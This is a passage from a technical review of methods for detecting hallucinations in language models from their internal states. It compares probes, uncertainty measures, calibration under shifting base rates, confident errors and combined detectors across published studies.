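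*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tests more languages, using a detector that combines hidden-state statistics from many layers. With Mistral-7B on translated versions of HaluEval, the detector scored 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla (Bengali) and 0.79 in Amharic. But it isn't clear whether Alvi and colleagues trained it only on English, so the scores may not measure transfer. Translation may also preserve some of the clues that make HaluEval's false answers easy to spot from their text.

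### From one model to another

A probe's weights can't always be applied to another model. A probe for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in a hidden state, so it can't be applied to Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. Even if two models' hidden states are the same size, the same position may represent something different in each.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions and improved on MMLU-Pro. This is evidence that the method works on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but not that a detector trained on a small model can be used on a large one.

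A probe can still work after its model is trained further. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to judge whether answers were true, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 69% to 75% with logistic regression and from 70% to 74% with the difference between averages. But this fine-tuning trained the model on the probe's own task, so an ordinary update might not improve the probe's accuracy and could reduce it. An observer model avoids this problem because the user can keep the same observer when the model that writes the answers changes.

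### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

Even if a detector ranks answers equally well on a new task, the share of flagged answers that are actually hallucinated can change greatly. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for correct answers and 1.81 for hallucinated ones. Its AUROC is Φ(1.81/√2), or 0.90. A threshold of 0.97, which is 0.84 below the hallucination average, catches 80% of hallucinations but also flags about 17% of correct answers.

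Neither the 80% nor the 17% depends on how common hallucinations are, but the mix of alarms does. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers:

| Base rate | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 560 | 50 | 92% |
| 35% | 280 | 108 | 72% |
| 20% | 160 | 133 | 55% |
| 5% | 40 | 158 | 20% |

When 35% of answers contain hallucinations, about the same share as in RAGTruth's test set, nearly three quarters of the detector's alarms are correct. When 5% do, only one in five alarms is correct, with the same detector, threshold and AUROC. This is also why the Grounding Probe's warnings were so unreliable on GPT-4's answers, even though it ranked them fairly well.

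Differences of this size occur in practice. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4% of its answers to questions, while Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 95% of its business descriptions, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Error rates can also vary widely between languages. In Datta and colleagues' test on capitals, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 14% of the questions wrong in English and about 69% wrong in Urdu.

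Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be right, but the detector misses more hallucinations. In the example, if 5% of answers are hallucinations, the threshold has to rise from 0.97 to about 2.01 for half of the alarms to be right. The detector then flags only 2% of correct answers, but it catches 42% of hallucinations instead of 80%.

If scores shift on a new task, the old threshold can fail even though the AUROC stays the same. If every answer scored 1 point higher, the AUROC would still be 0.90, but the old threshold would flag 97% of hallucinations and 51% of correct answers. If every answer scored 1 point lower, it would flag 44% of hallucinations and 2% of correct answers. If every answer scored 3 points higher, it would flag nearly everything, and an AUROC calculated from its yes-or-no decisions would be 0.51.

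### Calibration

A probability from logistic regression is easier to interpret than a raw score only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are hallucinated. AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving all the probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged, but about 70% of the answers rated at 35% would then be hallucinated.

If only the base rate changes, a simple formula restores calibration:

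new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

Suppose someone calibrated a detector at a base rate of 35% and uses it where the base rate is 5%. The odds of hallucination are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 at the first rate and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at the second, so the correction multiplies all odds by about 0.098. An answer given a 70% probability of hallucination has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which become 0.23, or a probability of 19%. In logistic regression, the same correction subtracts 2.33 from the constant b.

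The correction doesn't change the ranking, and it requires only an estimate of the new base rate. But it assumes that hallucinated and correct answers each keep the same distribution of scores. A new task or language can easily break this assumption. SAPLMA, for example, needed a much higher threshold on model-written statements than on template sentences.

A calibrated probability also lets a user choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the user should flag any answer with a probability of hallucination above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%.

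### What data a user needs to reset the threshold

The safest way to set a new threshold is to have people label a random sample of answers from the same model, task and language as in actual use. The sample size needed depends on what the user wants to control.

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers and people check 400 answers. They would find about 380 correct answers, enough to estimate a detector's false-alarm rate of 17% to within about 4 percentage points. But they would find only about 20 hallucinations, so an estimate that the detector catches 80% of hallucinations (its recall) could be off by about 18 points. To estimate recall to within 8 points, they would need about 100 hallucinations, which means checking around 2,000 answers, or more if the model hallucinates less often.

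Estimating the share of alarms that are right takes less work, because people only have to check flagged answers. If they checked 100 alarms and 20% were right, the estimate would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points. It wouldn't show how many hallucinations the detector missed.

Unlabelled answers can also be used to set a threshold. A user with time to review 10% of answers can set it so that the detector flags the top 10%. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a system withholds its least confident answers. They report that withholding 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on TriviaQA raised accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. However, their appendix gives the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so it isn't clear which answers these figures describe.

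Token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which would have distorted the detector's inputs. Alansari and colleagues therefore used unlabelled answers to rescale each input separately in each language, so that it followed a standard bell curve. This corrects for differences unrelated to hallucination, but it can also remove differences that reflect it. If a model hallucinates in 14% of its answers in one language and 69% in another, inputs that vary with hallucination should differ between the two. After rescaling, these inputs have the same overall distribution in both languages, so the detector may flag a similar share of answers in each, and checking for this requires labelled answers.

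## Can it catch errors the model is sure of?

Many of the metrics described so far, including EigenScore and the entropy of token probabilities, measure uncertainty, so they detect a hallucination only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. They should miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, such as the Detroit Red Wings answer that got the same EigenScore as a correct one.

Here, a model is "sure" of an answer if it assigns that answer a high probability or repeats it when asked again. A model "knows" a fact if it can state that fact reliably.

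Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more from the same model to the same question. The two models made 17 errors in total. In six of these, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one. A detector based on disagreement could catch those six only by flagging every answer.

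### How confident errors limit an agreement score

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. Three models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset of questions that require calculations from companies' financial filings. Wang had each model answer each question eight more times and counted the original answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

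These results set a ceiling for any score based only on agreement. Let u be the share of errors that are confident and v the share of correct answers that are confident. A confident error ties with a confident correct answer and looks safer than an unsure correct one. Even if the score ranked every other pair perfectly, it could reach only

highest possible AUROC = 1 − u + uv/2

| Model | Errors that are confident (u) | Correct answers that are confident (v) | Ceiling | Measured AUROC |
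|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 91% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 85% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Qwen3-8B gave the most correct answers of the three models, but it made most of its errors with high confidence. Its agreement score is already close to its upper limit, so a better formula for agreement would hardly help.

### Knowledge and certainty

Confident errors can have different causes, and the cause may determine whether anything inside the model reveals the error. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one:

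| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test for knowledge, Simhi and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They took the most probable token at every step in one run and sampled with some randomness in the other five. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of the facts counted as known and about 30% as unknown. On Natural Questions, about a third counted as known and 60% to 64% as unknown. They left out the 3% to 5% of questions that fell in between.

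They then asked the known questions again with a different preamble. Some preambles requested accurate answers, some imitated a character such as a nervous speaker, and some were ordinary requests for help. Another contained deliberate typos and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The models got 3.7% to 13.9% of the known questions wrong this time. After an instruction to be truthful and accurate, for example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The preamble may not explain every change, because the knowledge test included three example questions with answers and the later prompts included only one.

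Steering results supported the distinction between known and unknown facts. Simhi and colleagues calculated the difference between the average internal states for correct and wrong answers and added it at 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions about known facts but only 5% to 7% of those about unknown ones. Roy and colleagues, who steered at a single layer and didn't separate known from unknown facts, had corrected none of their models' trivia answers.

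### How common are confident errors?

*HACK* measures certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers, using equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were still above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

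These errors make up a much smaller share of all answers. Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could otherwise answer correctly, and about 18% of those wrong answers had a high first-token probability. Such high-probability errors therefore occurred on roughly 1% of these questions.

Several of the same researchers had found similar rates earlier that year in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025). They used the Alice and Bob preamble and one in which a child asks for help with a school project. On questions the model knew, its certainty was above the best threshold in between 10% and 40% of errors. Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger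 Gemma-2-27B was also at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

To check that the confident errors weren't just noise, *HACK* compared those made after each of the two preambles. The overlap (errors in both groups divided by errors in either) was 7% to 36%, versus 2% to 13% for random groups of errors of the same size. But the *least* certain errors also overlapped more than random ones, at 10% to 29%. Part of the overlap therefore shows only that a model's certainty about a question changes little from one preamble to another.

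### How detectors do on confident errors

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested systems that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain. All of them let a substantial share of the errors through, and the one that counted how many different answers the model gave did worst. *HACK* extended the comparison to other kinds of method and scored each by the share of confident errors it dealt with. Prompting the model to check itself did worst, followed by certainty measures. A linear probe on hidden states did better. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved it slightly more, putting it 1% to 5% ahead of existing methods.

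Certainty measures were almost bound to do poorly here, because they were used to select these errors. The more informative result is that the ordinary probe did only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors in general.

Simhi and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish errors on known questions from correct answers, using prompts with one kind of preamble, and then tested them on prompts with the other kinds. The probes lost less than 5% of their performance, even though different preambles mostly caused errors on different questions. This suggests that some errors made despite knowledge leave a trace in the hidden states, which any internal metric would need in order to detect them.

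The result is narrow because a new preamble is a much smaller change than a new task, and all the questions in each test came from one trivia dataset. The test also covered all errors on known questions, including errors the model was unsure of. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they induced with prompts may differ from naturally occurring ones.

Wang's study avoids that last problem, because the models made their errors on ordinary financial questions. These are the AUROCs for separating wrong answers from correct ones when all eight repeats agreed:

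| Model | Best output-side signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probes did clearly better than the output-side signals, which included token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer. They were especially useful for sign errors, such as reporting a loss as a gain. Their AUROCs on these errors were 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for a trained combination of the output-side signals.

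An AUROC of 0.5 is too low a baseline here. Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing. The probe still reached 0.625 over all answers in a smaller test, by using surface features of the text. So only about 0.08 to 0.14 of the probes' AUROC on confident answers may come from anything the models had learned.

Most of the signal was also present before the model began its answer, so the probes may mainly detect questions the model tends to get wrong rather than whether a particular answer is false.

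Even so, a probe like this could help a reviewer. Of Qwen3-8B's confident answers, 23% were wrong. Among the 5% that the probe rated most suspicious, 79% were wrong, but these included only 17% of all the confident errors. The probes also needed training on the task they were used on, since moving them between FinQA and another financial dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

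Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked more closely at what a detector learns from a model's right and wrong answers. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. A linear probe at the last layer made the prediction. The training also adjusted the model through a small set of added weights, so this method could find signals an ordinary probe would miss.

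Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options) / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. The two quantities differ most when the model is confident and wrong.

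Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data.

That average combines very different results across subjects. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

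The likely reason is that the arithmetic test closely resembled the training data. It consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the models had trained on one-digit addition and on harder multiplication. The medical test covered separate fields, such as ophthalmology. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine and other academic subjects, their predictions also followed consistency more than accuracy. Across individual questions, the predictions tended to follow consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data, though there were many exceptions (the correlation was 0.49).

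Consistency is easy to calculate from a model's output probabilities, so a probe at the last layer might simply be reading it from there. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained the probe at a middle layer. Its predictions still followed consistency, but on arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency.

Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general signal of how settled an answer is and, separately, which familiar topics they do badly on. This could also explain Wang's results. A probe trained on financial questions could learn which ones a model tends to get wrong. Such a probe would work before the model answers, catch some confident errors and do worse on a different dataset.

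They also suggest that confident errors may be undetectable from a model's internals, because a model can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a different training method might find a signal that theirs missed. The experiment also covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

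### What can a metric detect for each type of error?

The bottom row of the grid in *HACK* combines errors where the model lacks a fact and guesses with errors where it has learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* explicitly excludes errors that the model treats as true, so the two studies provide little evidence about how well detectors work on false beliefs.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) roughly separates the types by changing the wording and other settings. For 62% of the questions that two models first got wrong, the models gave a correct answer under at least one variation, while for 36% they never answered correctly or admitted uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the models to admit uncertainty, the 36% fell to 4%, because they now did so at least once for most of these questions. This suggests that missing knowledge is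 much more common than a firm false belief, at least on the trivia and short factual questions tested.

| Type of error | What an internal metric could detect | What needs an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Uncertainty or an unfamiliar subject | The missing fact |
| Known but misstated | Hesitation, and some confident errors with a trained probe | Often nothing, though a source can settle which answer is right |
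| False belief learned in training | Perhaps that the model often errs on this topic | Both detecting and correcting the error |

**Missing knowledge** is the easiest type of error for an uncertainty metric to detect, because guesses tend to vary. In Kim and colleagues' tests, uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to questions on which the model could admit it was unsure. Galeone and colleagues' probe also separated invented subjects from real ones before the model answered. Cheang and colleagues found that detection is harder when a strong association produces the same plausible guess every time. In either case, a system can use the metric to decide whether to decline or search, but the metric can't supply the missing fact.

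**Known but misstated.** The probe results in *HACK* apply most directly to this type. Wang's financial errors are similar, since the model was given the figures it needed and often miscalculated. Rephrasing the question may produce the right answer, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, only 13% to 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer for the typical recoverable question, so the most common answer could still be wrong. *HACK* is much stricter, counting an answer as known only if the model gets it right six times out of six.

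If a model learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, its probabilities and repeated answers won't reveal the error. A probe could learn from labelled answers that the model is often wrong on a topic, but those labels are an outside source. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) therefore recommends comparing such answers with external evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the errors that persisted under every wording when the model had the option of admitting uncertainty. Detectors that read internal states did better on persistent errors than those that relied on the model's stated confidence. Even methods that gave the models external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors, possibly because the supplied material often didn't contain the missing fact.

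## What does it add to other signals, and does combining them help?

Researchers can measure how much an internal metric adds by building the best detector they can from the output text and token probabilities, then adding the metric and seeing how much detection improves.

### Signals that don't need hidden states

The cheapest signals are perplexity and average token entropy, which each summarise an answer's token probabilities in one number.

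Stated confidence comes from asking the model to give a figure, such as "90% sure", or to judge whether its own answer is true or false. In the second case, the detector uses the probability the model assigns to the word "False" as its score.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 because simpler measures of agreement treated two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement. Farquhar and co-authors then applied it to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and words every answer differently. Seven answers name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The entropy over these three groups is

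−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Counting every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or 2.30, the same as if the model had named ten different cities.

*OpenHalDet* compares these signals on the same answers from four open models. The table shows average AUROCs over its question-answering datasets, with SAPLMA, the trained detector that reads hidden states, for comparison:

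| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| True-or-false judgement | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy with every model, although semantic entropy required five extra answers per question. SAPLMA had the highest score in each column, tied with the model's own judgement for Qwen3-14B, but it had the advantage of training on labelled answers from each dataset. On news summaries, no method in the benchmark scored above 0.70.

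Other tests rank the output-side signals differently. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged results over twelve datasets for each of three models. Semantic entropy scored 0.68 to 0.69, slightly more than token entropy at 0.66 to 0.68. The true-or-false judgement scored only 0.51 to 0.59, and the researchers suggest it may be sensitive to the prompt's wording. Comparing an internal metric with just one output-side signal could therefore make it look much better or worse than it is.

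### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined many of these signals before adding hidden states. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks.

In the recall task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its identifier from one of two public catalogues, ATT&CK and CWE. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that was in neither catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. About 8% of Qwen's answers and 4% of Llama's contained an invented identifier.

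The other task had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions, and each model got 18% to 19% of them wrong.

The baseline used five kinds of information:

- the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter)
- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, plus stated confidence in the recall task
- the prompt

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each kind, then a second-level logistic regression to combine the five scores. They next trained a linear probe on hidden states from about 70% of the way through the model and gave its score to the second-level regression as a sixth input. Everything else stayed the same, so any improvement came from the hidden states. These are the AUROCs:

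| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are larger than sampling error would explain, but the gain for Qwen on recall amounts to fewer than two more correctly ordered pairs per thousand, compared with about six more per hundred for Llama on multiple choice.

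On its own, the probe scored far higher on recall, with an AUROC above 0.91, but it added least to the other signals there. A high AUROC for a probe is therefore a poor guide to how much the probe would improve an existing detector.

### Why the recall task left little room

The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826 with Qwen. The same identifiers recurred in answers to different prompts, so a classifier could learn which were invented and recognise them later. Li and colleagues put all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set, but allowed the same identifier to appear in both. In a related experiment, about 94% of the test statements about identifiers appeared word for word in the training data.

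A perfect detector could have improved on the baseline of 0.9889 by only 0.0111. The hidden states closed about 14% of that gap, and about 14% of the gap for Llama. On multiple choice, they closed 16% of the gap for Qwen and 24% for Llama. By this measure, the two tasks differ much less than they do in raw gains.

Improving the probe made little difference to its gain over the baseline. Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a statement that it existed in the catalogue and took the hidden states from that statement. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

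A test on unfamiliar identifiers would be more informative. Li and colleagues planned one, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of Qwen's answers into a single group, which they couldn't divide. They also divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029, as we would expect if memorised identifiers had limited the original gain. But they also labelled the answers differently in this test, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

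### How much depends on the baseline

The multiple-choice gains would also have looked much larger against a weaker baseline. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and the agreement between answers from the baseline, its score for Qwen fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector became less accurate, falling from 0.849 to 0.825.

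A stronger baseline had the opposite effect. The original baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation that Llama usually wrote with it. Adding the full response to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so its gain barely changed.

Combining signals can also slightly lower the score. For Qwen on multiple choice, a detector using only token probabilities and agreement scored 0.826, while the full baseline, which adds four other kinds of information, scored 0.820. Measured against the simpler detector, the gain from adding hidden states is 0.023 instead of 0.029.

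The baseline could have been stronger still. It represented text mainly by counts of words and short character sequences, and a trained language model might have extracted more information from the same text. It also left out semantic entropy, but this probably matters little for multiple-choice questions, because grouping answers by meaning amounts to grouping them by letter, and the baseline already included agreement between repeated choices.

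The choice of text baseline can matter a lot on HaluBench. The best probes in *PARALLAX* scored 0.91, which was 0.14 more than text similarity. But in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a classifier based on word counts reached 0.84 from the answer alone, without the question or the source. If the two test sets are comparable, the stronger baseline cuts the probes' advantage in half, to 0.07.

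A probe can still improve a strong text detector. On RAGTruth, adding the Grounding Probe to a trained text detector raised the AUROC by 0.060. Li and colleagues' study covers only two small models, one subject and mostly short answers, so its exact gains probably won't carry over to summaries or long explanations.

### Combining different measures of spread

A different way to improve on one internal metric is to combine it with other internal metrics. The detector of Srey and colleagues, SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), measures how much each token's hidden state varies from layer to layer. It calculates three numbers per token:

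1. Generalised variance is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix across layers. It resembles the hidden score, but compares one token's states at different layers instead of different tokens at one layer.
2. Circular variance measures how much the direction changes. The program scales each layer's hidden state to length 1, averages them and subtracts the length of the average from 1. With two layers, the result is 0 if the states point the same way, 0.29 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite.
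3. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

A small transformer then processes these numbers in order, along with a compressed version of the hidden states. Keeping the order can reveal where an error occurs. For example, in the false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, the generalised variance rises sharply at "Portugal".

The table gives average AUROCs for Ministral-8B with different inputs. The first column covers twelve datasets, with training data from the same task, and the second covers seven, with training data from other tasks:

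| Input | Same task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.755 | 0.494 |
| The three numbers per token | 0.763 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.781 | 0.587 |

The full combination scored 0.018 higher than the three numbers alone on familiar tasks, but 0.019 lower on new tasks. Hidden states contain much more detail than three numbers per token, and Srey and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for a detector to learn features specific to one task.

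Much of the benefit came from token entropy, an output-side signal. Without it, the two measures of spread scored 0.713 on familiar tasks. The comparison doesn't include a transformer trained only on token entropy, so we can't tell how much the measures of spread add. The labels for TriviaQA and another dataset are also a concern, because they came from ROUGE-L, which penalises long answers, and a detector that reads every token in order can easily learn how long an answer is.

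### Combining layers

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, combined hidden states from nine neighbouring layers. Their detector, LOTUS, treats an answer's hidden states as a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers with one dimension each for layers, tokens and the values in a hidden state. It works in three steps:

1. It summarises each value over all the answer's tokens by its maximum, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. Answers of any length then have summaries of the same size.
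2. It compresses the summaries with a Tucker decomposition, which finds a few combinations of layers and 64 combinations of hidden-state values that retain as much of the variation as possible. This leaves 896 numbers per answer.
3. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, turns those numbers into one score.

LOTUS outperformed an earlier trained detector, HARP, in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.071. But HARP uses a different layer, different features and a different classifier, so this doesn't show that combining layers helped. Sharma and colleagues also ran a much fairer comparison, in which they compressed the best single layer to 896 numbers and used the same random forest:

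| Layers | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 |
| Best single layer | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.831 |

The best single layer did about as well as all nine. Lee and colleagues had also gained almost nothing by averaging probes from five layers. LOTUS does have a practical advantage, since its compression step needs less than a quarter as many fitted parameters as the single-layer version's.

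Even the random forest may be unnecessary. With Qwen2.5-7B, logistic regression on 64 numbers from one layer reached 0.890 on TyDiQA-GP and 0.879 on TruthfulQA, although Sharma and colleagues tested it on a different data split.

How Sharma and colleagues divided the data affected the results much more than the number of layers did. The models answered each question ten times. When they split individual answers at random instead of keeping each question's answers together, most questions appeared in both the training and test sets, and AUROCs rose by as much as 0.13. A small gain from a new combination therefore means little unless the combined detector and the one it is compared with were both tested on questions they hadn't seen.

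They also compared correct and hallucinated answers to the same question. LOTUS scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on these pairs, so it wasn't just identifying difficult questions.

### Combining hundreds of features

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, ran each source and answer through a separate observer model. They describe 18 features, including attention to the source, attention entropy and the sizes of hidden states. They calculate several of these for every layer or attention head, so the detector receives between 491 and 2,135 numbers per answer. One of those numbers is the score from HHEM-2.1, a separate model that checks text against a source. A final logistic regression combines the outputs of four kinds of classifier.

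The ensemble's best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.81 to 0.84 across seven observers. Singh and colleagues compare these with 0.73 for ReDeEP, which also combines two scores. They don't report the AUROC of HHEM-2.1 or any other single feature on the same answers, so we can't tell how much the other features contribute.

One of their features is a weighted average of attention to the source, with weights learned from labelled answers. It scored 0.43 to 0.52 higher than the plain average, but they report only the difference, not the two scores. A gain of 0.5 could be a rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which the weights could produce just by reversing a score that had ranked answers backwards.

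The Grounding Probe, a single weighted sum, reached 0.88 to 0.89 on a different set of RAGTruth answers. The comparison isn't exact, but it gives no reason to think hundreds of hand-designed features work better than one well-trained direction.

Two other studies report larger gains from combining signals. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) examines models that send each token through a few of many specialised components. On one such model, OLMoE, a combined detector scored 0.882, compared with 0.817 for the hidden score alone. But the combined detector was trained on labelled answers, while the hidden score is a fixed formula, so training may account for some of the difference.

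*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that describe images. Combining all its detection methods gave an AUROC of 0.89, 0.06 higher than using only a token's position in the text. This is good evidence that the other methods add something to position, but it doesn't show that combining several internal signals works better than using the best one alone. In *PARALLAX*, stacking several methods didn't help.

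### Checking against an outside source

Li and colleagues labelled the answers in their recall task by looking up each identifier in the catalogues. The same lookup would have worked better than any of these detectors, because it would catch every invented identifier with almost no effort.

Most claims are harder to check. If the user has supplied a document, a separate model can compare the answer with it. Otherwise, the system must first find a relevant source, which takes more time and can fail.

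A model trained to check claims against documents can outperform a complicated internal detector. Singh and colleagues tested their ensemble on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they hadn't used for training. The ensemble's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported answers) was 67% to 70%, while MiniCheck-FT5, a trained checker, reached 75%. The researchers attribute the ensemble's weaker result to the collection's longer source documents, since they had cut their training documents to 1,200 characters. Depending on the observer, six to nine of their signals reversed direction on the new data, while the HHEM-2.1 score remained stable.

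Checking every answer may still be too slow or expensive, particularly if it involves a web search or a human reviewer. Developers could then use an internal metric to choose which answers to check. For example, the earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flagged 198 of 1,000 answers, including 40 of the 50 hallucinations.

Suppose the outside check recognises 90% of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The results would be:

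| Answers checked | Number of checks | Hallucinations found | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 45 | 48 |
| A random selection | 198 | 9 | 9 |
| Those the detector flags | 198 | 36 | 8 |

Checking only the answers the detector flags cuts the number of checks by 80% and still finds 36 of the 50 hallucinations. It also makes rejections more reliable. When the system checks every answer, about half of those it rejects are correct, because correct answers are so common. When it checks only flagged answers, that share falls to 18%.

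Using a detector to choose which outputs to check saves computation only if the detector needs much less of it than the check does. A linear probe on the writing model's own hidden states adds very little, but an observer model has to read the whole source and answer again, so it might be simpler to run a text checker on everything. Choosing by semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate repeated answers.

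With calibrated probabilities, a user can work out which answers are worth checking. Ignoring the cost of wrongly rejected answers, a check pays for itself if

probability of hallucination × share of hallucinations the check catches × cost of a missed hallucination > cost of the check

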